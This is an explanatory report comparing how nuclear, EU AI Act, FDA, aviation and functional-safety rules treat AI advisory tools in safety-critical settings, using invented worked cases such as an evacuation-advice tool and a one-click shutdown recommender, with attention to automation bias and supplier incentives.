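*Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is a broad technical report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in September 2025. Its longest chapters cover benefits, data, and the design and maintenance of AI systems. Human factors, graded approaches and explainability get about a page each. A graded approach means asking for more evidence where failure could do more harm, so a search tool faces lighter checks than a system that advises on evacuation. Explainability is how well people can understand why a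 system produced an output. Because it covers these subjects so briefly, the report is more useful as an introduction for companies than as a manual for reviewers. By April 2026 the IAEA was preparing another document, on the safety and security of nuclear AI.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project is a sandbox for several countries. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes its first main workshop, where about 30 regulators, plant operators, suppliers and other specialists met in Toronto in October 2025. They considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors live data from many sensors and reports behaviour outside the expected range. The system was meant to detect faults early, track changing risks, help schedule maintenance and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

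The last aim is the most troublesome. A plant might keep a temperature 10 degrees below its limit because operators need several minutes to notice a problem. If an AI monitor warns them sooner, the plant might reduce that margin to 4 degrees. The tool still only advises, but the plant now depends on its warning. The American Nuclear Society reported in April 2026 that participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use.

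The participants discussed a mock case for the system's safety, security and environmental protection. They suggested:

- having someone independent verify the data, and keeping a record of where the data came from
- setting tight boundaries so that the AI doesn't operate outside the conditions it was trained on
- confirming its output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using it only to supplement conventional analysis.

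They also wanted AI systems to give quantitative justifications that auditors can check, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency. The project recommended working groups on standards for verification and validation, practical limits for AI, and training. These proposals are sensible, but the exercise used an imaginary system, so it couldn't test whether any of these checks would catch an error.

A second workshop, in Korea in May 2026, compared AI agents that plan maintenance under human supervision with fully autonomous ones. In *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop in Korea* (2026), the OECD NEA promised a public report on the findings.

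### Which documents bind

Most of what regulators have published about AI is advice, while the binding rules mostly don't mention it.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| NRC regulations and the conditions of a plant's licence | Binding |
| NRC Regulatory Guides | Accepted methods; a plant can propose another, but may have to follow a guide that its licence refers to |
| NUREG-0711 | Guidance for the NRC's reviewers |
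| UK safety law and nuclear site licence conditions | Binding, though they mostly set goals |
| ONR's sandbox findings | Not a formal regulatory position |
| The three regulators' principles of 2024 | Neither requirements nor guidance |
| IAEA report of 2025 | Expert advice, without the consensus of all member states |
| RegLab reports | Recommendations |

OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* states that taking part is not a shortcut through regulation or an endorsement of a product. A supplier's participation therefore does not show that its tool works.

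The three regulators' principles are not binding, but they can still affect how a plant is reviewed. The plant's reviewers helped write them and will probably ask about the same subjects.

### An evidence file for a protective-action tool

Suppose a nuclear plant wants an AI tool that recommends evacuation, sheltering or no action for each of 12 districts during an emergency. ONR's sandbox used a mock assurance case with three claims that would also suit this tool: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. All the details and results below are invented.

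**The requirements are sufficiently defined.** The tool advises the plant's dose specialist on releases from this reactor, but not on fires in the spent fuel pool. It must answer within five minutes and show the release size it has assumed. Its most serious error would be to recommend no action for a district that would exceed the dose guideline. If it gives no answer, or nobody can confirm its advice in time, the plant uses its standard recommendation for the area within two miles of the plant and up to five miles downwind.

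The supplier of an advisory tool reports no serious errors in 36,000 tests, which would be enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 if the tests were independent. The supplier ran 3,000 simulated releases and counted each of the 12 districts separately, but one wrong wind direction would affect several districts at once. The reviewer therefore counts 3,000 tests, which support an error rate below about 1 in 1,000. The reviewer then finds that the same dispersion code produced both the training and test cases, and asks for another 3,000 releases from a different code. The tool makes four serious errors in these, all in light, shifting winds. The supplier changes the tool so that it gives no answer in such conditions, then tests it on new cases.

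Conventional software checks each output. It rejects any recommendation that covers less than the plant's standard area, and it recalculates the doses with an ordinary dispersion code and shows any disagreement. Neither check can correct a wrong estimate of the release, since the dispersion code uses the same estimate.

Twelve emergency teams then use the tool in exercises that include wrong advice.

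| Planted error | Teams that caught it |
|---|---|
| Wind direction reversed | 11 of 12 |
| Nursing home left out | 7 of 12 |
| Release estimate ten times too low | 3 of 12 |

Most teams check the wind data against a weather station, but few question the release estimate, which looks like a measurement. The plant changes the display to show whether the number came from a working monitor or an assumption, and has the specialist make a rough estimate before seeing the tool's. In a second trial with 12 new teams, 9 notice the error.

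**The system will keep meeting them.** The plant names an owner for the tool, locks the software version and reruns the tests whenever the reactor's fuel, the weather model or the district boundaries change. An exercise each year includes a planted error. Scoring weather forecasts can reveal drift in the wind data, but the release estimate has no comparable check, so verifying it depends on simulations and exercises.

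Three of the 12 teams still missed a tenfold error in the second trial, so the reviewer should not accept the tool as the main basis for reducing protective actions. The evidence would support a narrower use, in which the tool can suggest adding districts to the standard area but not removing any. An error could still cause an unnecessary evacuation, but it couldn't leave people with less protection than the existing plan gives them, as long as the specialist issues the standard recommendation without waiting for the tool.

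A US plant can change its emergency plan without NRC approval only if it shows that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness. The evidence file would help the plant make that judgement. But no NRC licence would cover the tool if the county bought it for its own use. FEMA evaluates the plans and exercises of state and local governments around nuclear plants, so its evaluators would be the ones who most need to see how the teams handled the wrong advice.

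## What laws and standards count as advice

The evidence a supplier must produce often depends on how the rules classify its product, so suppliers have a reason to call their products advisory. That label alone doesn't reduce the evidence required under EU law, US medical rules, aviation guidance or industrial safety standards. But suppliers can often face lighter requirements, or avoid the rules altogether, if they meet a related condition, such as giving users time to check the advice.

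An invented case helps to compare the four. A gas-fired power station in the EU buys an AI tool that monitors its boiler and turbine. When the tool detects a dangerous fault, it recommends an emergency shutdown and displays a button that shuts the plant down with one click. If nobody clicks, the plant keeps running. The operator has 60 seconds before the equipment could fail dangerously, but needs 90 seconds to read the gauges that would confirm the fault. The tool has an advisory role because a person has to click.

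### The EU's definition of a safety component

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Their suppliers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and demonstrate accuracy. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as some pressure equipment does. It can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Suppliers of infrastructure tools on that list assess their own compliance.

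The EU AI Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat these as separate tests. The first depends on what the supplier intended, and the second on the consequences of failure. For example, an AI system that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently isn't meant to protect anyone, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

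In July 2026 the EU amended the definition because it thought the old one could class too many systems as high-risk. According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant "solely" for user assistance, convenience or better performance don't have a safety function.

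A tool that recommends a shutdown to prevent a boiler explosion does not solely assist its user. But its supplier might present the same software, with the same operator's screen, as an assistant that reduces unplanned downtime. Under the intention test, that description could help the supplier avoid the high-risk category.

The European Commission's draft guidelines limit this tactic. The Commission looks at the instructions, advertising and technical documents together, and a disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the material promotes a high-risk use. A supplier therefore can't advertise protection against explosions and then exclude that use in the terms of service. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the draft uses the old definition because it came out in May 2026, before the amendment.

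### Shutdown advice and grid warnings

Annex III covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission's draft adds that the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the AI's user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway".

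Whether a tool is high-risk depends on the industry as well as on what the tool does. Under the draft, AI in the nuclear part of a power plant falls outside this entry, although AI in its electrical parts could be included. The shutdown tool could therefore be high-risk at the gas-fired station but not at a nuclear plant, where a mistake might do far more harm. The nuclear plant would still have to satisfy its own regulator. Chemical works aren't on the list either, but they might have to comply through the rules on products, since the Commission's examples of safety components include AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown.

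The European Commission says human involvement doesn't affect whether an AI system's use is on the list of high-risk uses, but its electricity examples are hard to reconcile with this. It classifies a system that detects unusual grid data and supports decisions about shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not one that predicts an outage and warns the control centre. Its reasons include that the second system only gives the operator more options and that a false warning doesn't cause an outage.

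This argument covers false alarms but not missed faults. Suppose operators working alone miss 3 of every 100 developing faults. The AI misses 5, and the operators catch only 1 of those because they have grown used to waiting for its warnings. They now miss 4 faults instead of 3, even though the AI took no action on the grid.

The draft also treats maintenance advice inconsistently. It counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting those parts could directly endanger people, but it excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline because the existing safety systems still work independently of it. Considering these backup systems is reasonable, but maintenance advice can weaken them too, as the example of the two standby pumps showed.

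The gas-fired station's tool closely matches the high-risk example about shutdown procedures, so it is probably high-risk if the station counts as critical. The supplier's best counterargument would be that the AI is an extra warning, because a separate protection system shuts the plant down anyway.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a supplier can exempt a system whose use is on the Annex III list if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, compares decisions with past patterns, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption isn't available for safety components of products or for systems that profile people.

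For preparatory tasks, the Commission distinguishes general information from a recommendation about a particular case. A tool that finds the relevant law for an official deciding a benefit claim could be exempt, but one that evaluates the claim could not, because the Commission considers the tool's role decisive even if the official signs the decision. By the same logic, software that recommends a shutdown would not be exempt, though software that finds the shutdown procedure might be.

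In another of the Commission's examples, software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders is doing a narrow procedural task, but it no longer qualifies if it hides documents or labels them more or less useful. An alarm filter like the one discussed earlier would fail this test if it hid alarms, and might fail even if it only reordered them by importance.

Suppliers can't avoid the rules by dividing a product into parts that look harmless on their own. If one program detects a fault, another finds the procedure and a third displays the button, the Commission treats them as one system. A supplier also can't qualify for the exemption just by adding a requirement for human approval.

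Suppliers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, subject to checks by the authorities, and must register exempted systems. But a supplier that decides its tool isn't a safety component doesn't need the exemption, so it has nothing to register. Authorities may find these cases harder to notice than registered exemptions.

### Emergency calls and evacuation advice

Annex III also lists AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises first responders, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. This entry doesn't depend on the definition of a safety component, so software that suggests a priority for each call is listed even if a human dispatcher makes every decision. The exemption for preparatory tasks is unlikely to apply, because the software recommends a priority for a particular call.

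A tool that recommends which districts to evacuate fits the entry less clearly, because the entry covers calls, responders and patients but doesn't mention orders to the public. A county could therefore face stricter requirements for software that sets the priority of an ambulance call than for software that advises it to evacuate a town. Yet the evacuation tool would need at least as much evidence, since a county has thousands of past calls for testing its call software but very few past evacuations for testing the evacuation tool.

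### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias, which they must be able to stay aware of, especially when a system gives recommendations.

This protection applies only to high-risk systems. A supplier whose grid warning tool falls outside that category doesn't have to design it to guard against automation bias, even if users rely on it heavily.

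Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when they received faulty advice. The one-click tool could formally meet the requirement because its operator can read a warning about automation bias in the manual and is free to ignore the button. The operator still can't check the gauges in 60 seconds.

Under a separate duty, suppliers and users of any AI, high-risk or not, originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the July amendment, they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

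### The postponed dates

The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules. Those for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

One reason is that the technical standards aren't ready. Suppliers that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Suppliers therefore have little official detail on how much testing would satisfy Article 14.

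Systems in service before a cut-off date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private power station that installs the shutdown tool before the cut-off date could use it for years without meeting the new requirements. The plant would still be subject to other safety laws.

### US medicine and time to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

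- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a healthcare professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The agency published the first version on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. Software that meets all four conditions is "non-device" software and is not regulated as a device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

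The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgent decisions under the third condition. The new guidance mainly considers them under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the advice. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

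The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", but it does give an example. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that the FDA still regulates software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. A day might seem long enough to read a patient's notes, so a supplier can't assume that the term covers only decisions made within seconds.

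In a medical version of the shutdown case, software reads a patient's record and recommends stopping a drug infusion immediately, and a nurse has 60 seconds to confirm with one click. The nurse can't independently review the reasons in that time, so the FDA would probably regulate the software. If the software instead recommended a lower dose at the next morning's ward round and showed the laboratory results and guideline behind the advice, it might be exempt. If it analysed signals from a heart monitor, the FDA would regulate it in either case.

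The fourth condition is the most relevant to whether advice leaves a real decision to a person. But it concerns whether clinicians can review the advice, and they might not review it even when they can. Clinicians in the respiratory failure trial had the X-rays and test results and still followed a biased model. The FDA's test may therefore exempt advice that clinicians have time to check but don't, although it does not exempt advice that nobody has time to check.

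### Aviation's levels from assistance to automation

The EU largely leaves AI in aircraft to aviation law. It now also largely leaves AI in machinery to machinery law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that sorts systems by how the AI and the person share the work.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
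|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions or actions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, but can alert a person to step in | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels: assistance (level 1), teamwork between a person and the AI (level 2), and advanced automation (level 3). Even at level 1, developers have to assess the safety risks and show that they managed the data, training and testing properly. Where people need to understand an output to use it safely, the system also has to explain it. Level 2 adds requirements on communication and on how the person and the AI divide tasks and deal with failures.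 EASA's 2024 guidance doesn't yet cover level 3. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications for levels 1 and 2.

The evidence EASA requires depends on both an adviser's level and how serious a failure would be. An adviser that helps a pilot choose a more economical altitude and one that recommends shutting down an engine could both be level 1B. The engine adviser would need much stronger evidence, because a crew that shuts down its only working engine may lose the aircraft.

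The engine adviser is at level 1B if the pilot reads its recommendation and uses the ordinary engine controls, but probably at level 2A if clicking "accept" makes the system carry out the shutdown. The pilot has the same information and authority in both cases, but the second design removes a chance for the pilot or a colleague to notice a hand on the wrong lever and stop to check.

### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

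Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed, such as a valve closing when pressure gets too high. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety. It classifies AI by its connection to the safety equipment.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions |
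| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make automated decisions |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with the same distinction about automated decisions |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Not part of the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it |

TR 5469 combines these levels with three classes of technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II AI requires additional methods to show that the risk is low enough, and class III AI doesn't yet have a suitable set of methods. A small model with two inputs might be in class I, while a large language model is more likely to be in class III.

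If the power station uses the AI tool as part of its emergency shutdown function, the tool is at level A2, since it can't act without the operator's click. If a separate protection system handles emergency shutdown, level C fits better, because false recommendations can still cause extra shutdowns and operators who wait for the AI may respond later to a real fault. The supplier would struggle to justify level D, because operators could still follow the AI's advice even if every cable between it and the safety equipment were cut.

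Level C would also suit the maintenance adviser that causes extra reactor trips, a kind of tool the EU's infrastructure rules could miss. But the difference between A1 and A2, or between control and advice, can be a half-second click.

TR 5469 contains guidance rather than requirements, so a company can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, which would include requirements as well as guidance and examples.

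### Why the four sets of rules disagree

The results below use the medical and aviation versions of the case where those rules apply.

| Rules | Likely result for the one-click tool | What mainly decides it | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk at a critical gas-fired station | Intended purpose and the industry | A different purpose, or a separate system that prevents the harm |
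| FDA guidance | A regulated device | Time and reviewability | Enough time and information to check the advice |
| EASA levels | Level 2A, or 1B if the pilot uses the ordinary controls | Who carries out the action | Letting the AI act without direction |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Level A2, or C with separate protection | The tool's place in the safety system | Letting the AI act without a click |

If the power station gave its operator an hour to decide instead of 60 seconds, the operator could read every gauge and phone a colleague. The same change could exempt the medical version of the tool from FDA regulation. But it wouldn't change the tool's EASA level, its TR 5469 level, or its intended purpose under the AI Act.

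Adding a separate protection system could take the tool out of the EU's high-risk category and move it from A2 to C, because a missed fault would be less likely to hurt anyone. It wouldn't change the result under the FDA's fourth condition, since a backup doesn't help a nurse review the recommendation. In aviation, the level would stay the same, though the tool could require less evidence if its failure would be less serious.

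None of the four classifies a tool by how often its users accept wrong advice, so a tool would get the same classification in a plant with careless crews as in one with careful crews.

### What a lighter route encourages

One argument for a lighter route is that a full assessment can cost more than a small product would earn. Suppose a supplier develops a tool that finds shutdown procedures and can sell it to 10 plants for €30,000 each. If a full assessment costs €400,000, the supplier would lose money even if the software cost nothing to write. Operators would go on searching by hand, perhaps more slowly and with more mistakes, and the assessment requirement would not have made anyone safer.

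The FDA's new guidance allows more products onto the market without its prior review. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, links this to the agency's wish for wider and faster adoption of such products, especially those with AI. This seems a fair trade-off if clinicians can readily check the advice. It also leaves regulators more time for products whose mistakes are harder to catch.

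The objection is that adding a click costs suppliers much less than making advice easy to check. Suppose 5 of the shutdown tool's 100 recommendations are wrong. Operators accept 95 percent of the wrong ones because they have no time to check, and they fail to click in time for 3 percent of the right ones.

| | Unnecessary shutdowns | Necessary shutdowns that don't happen |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shuts the plant down by itself | 5 | 0 |
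| An operator has to click | 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 | 95 × 0.03 = 2.85 |

In this invented example, for every 400 recommendations, the click prevents one unnecessary shutdown and about 11 necessary ones. The click makes the plant less safe unless something else triggers the necessary shutdowns, yet it lowers the tool's level under both EASA's guidance and TR 5469. A supplier that wanted the lower level would have no reason to measure these numbers.

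The incentive is strongest where a supplier can avoid a set of rules entirely. Under EASA's guidance, moving from level 2 to level 1 removes some requirements, but the supplier must still do a safety assessment and testing. Software outside the FDA's definition of a device faces no device requirements. The FDA's conditions on review and time make that exemption harder to misuse, but a supplier can still benefit from describing an urgent decision as routine.

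Regulators could reduce the incentive by giving credit for human review only if the supplier has run trials in which the tool gives wrong advice, like the simulator trials for control-room crews. Document-search tools whose failures are harmless could skip these trials. For the one-click shutdown, a trial would show that operators can't read the gauges in 60 seconds. The supplier could then display the readings beside the button, give an earlier warning, or accept that the tool needs the same evidence as one that shuts the plant down by itself.
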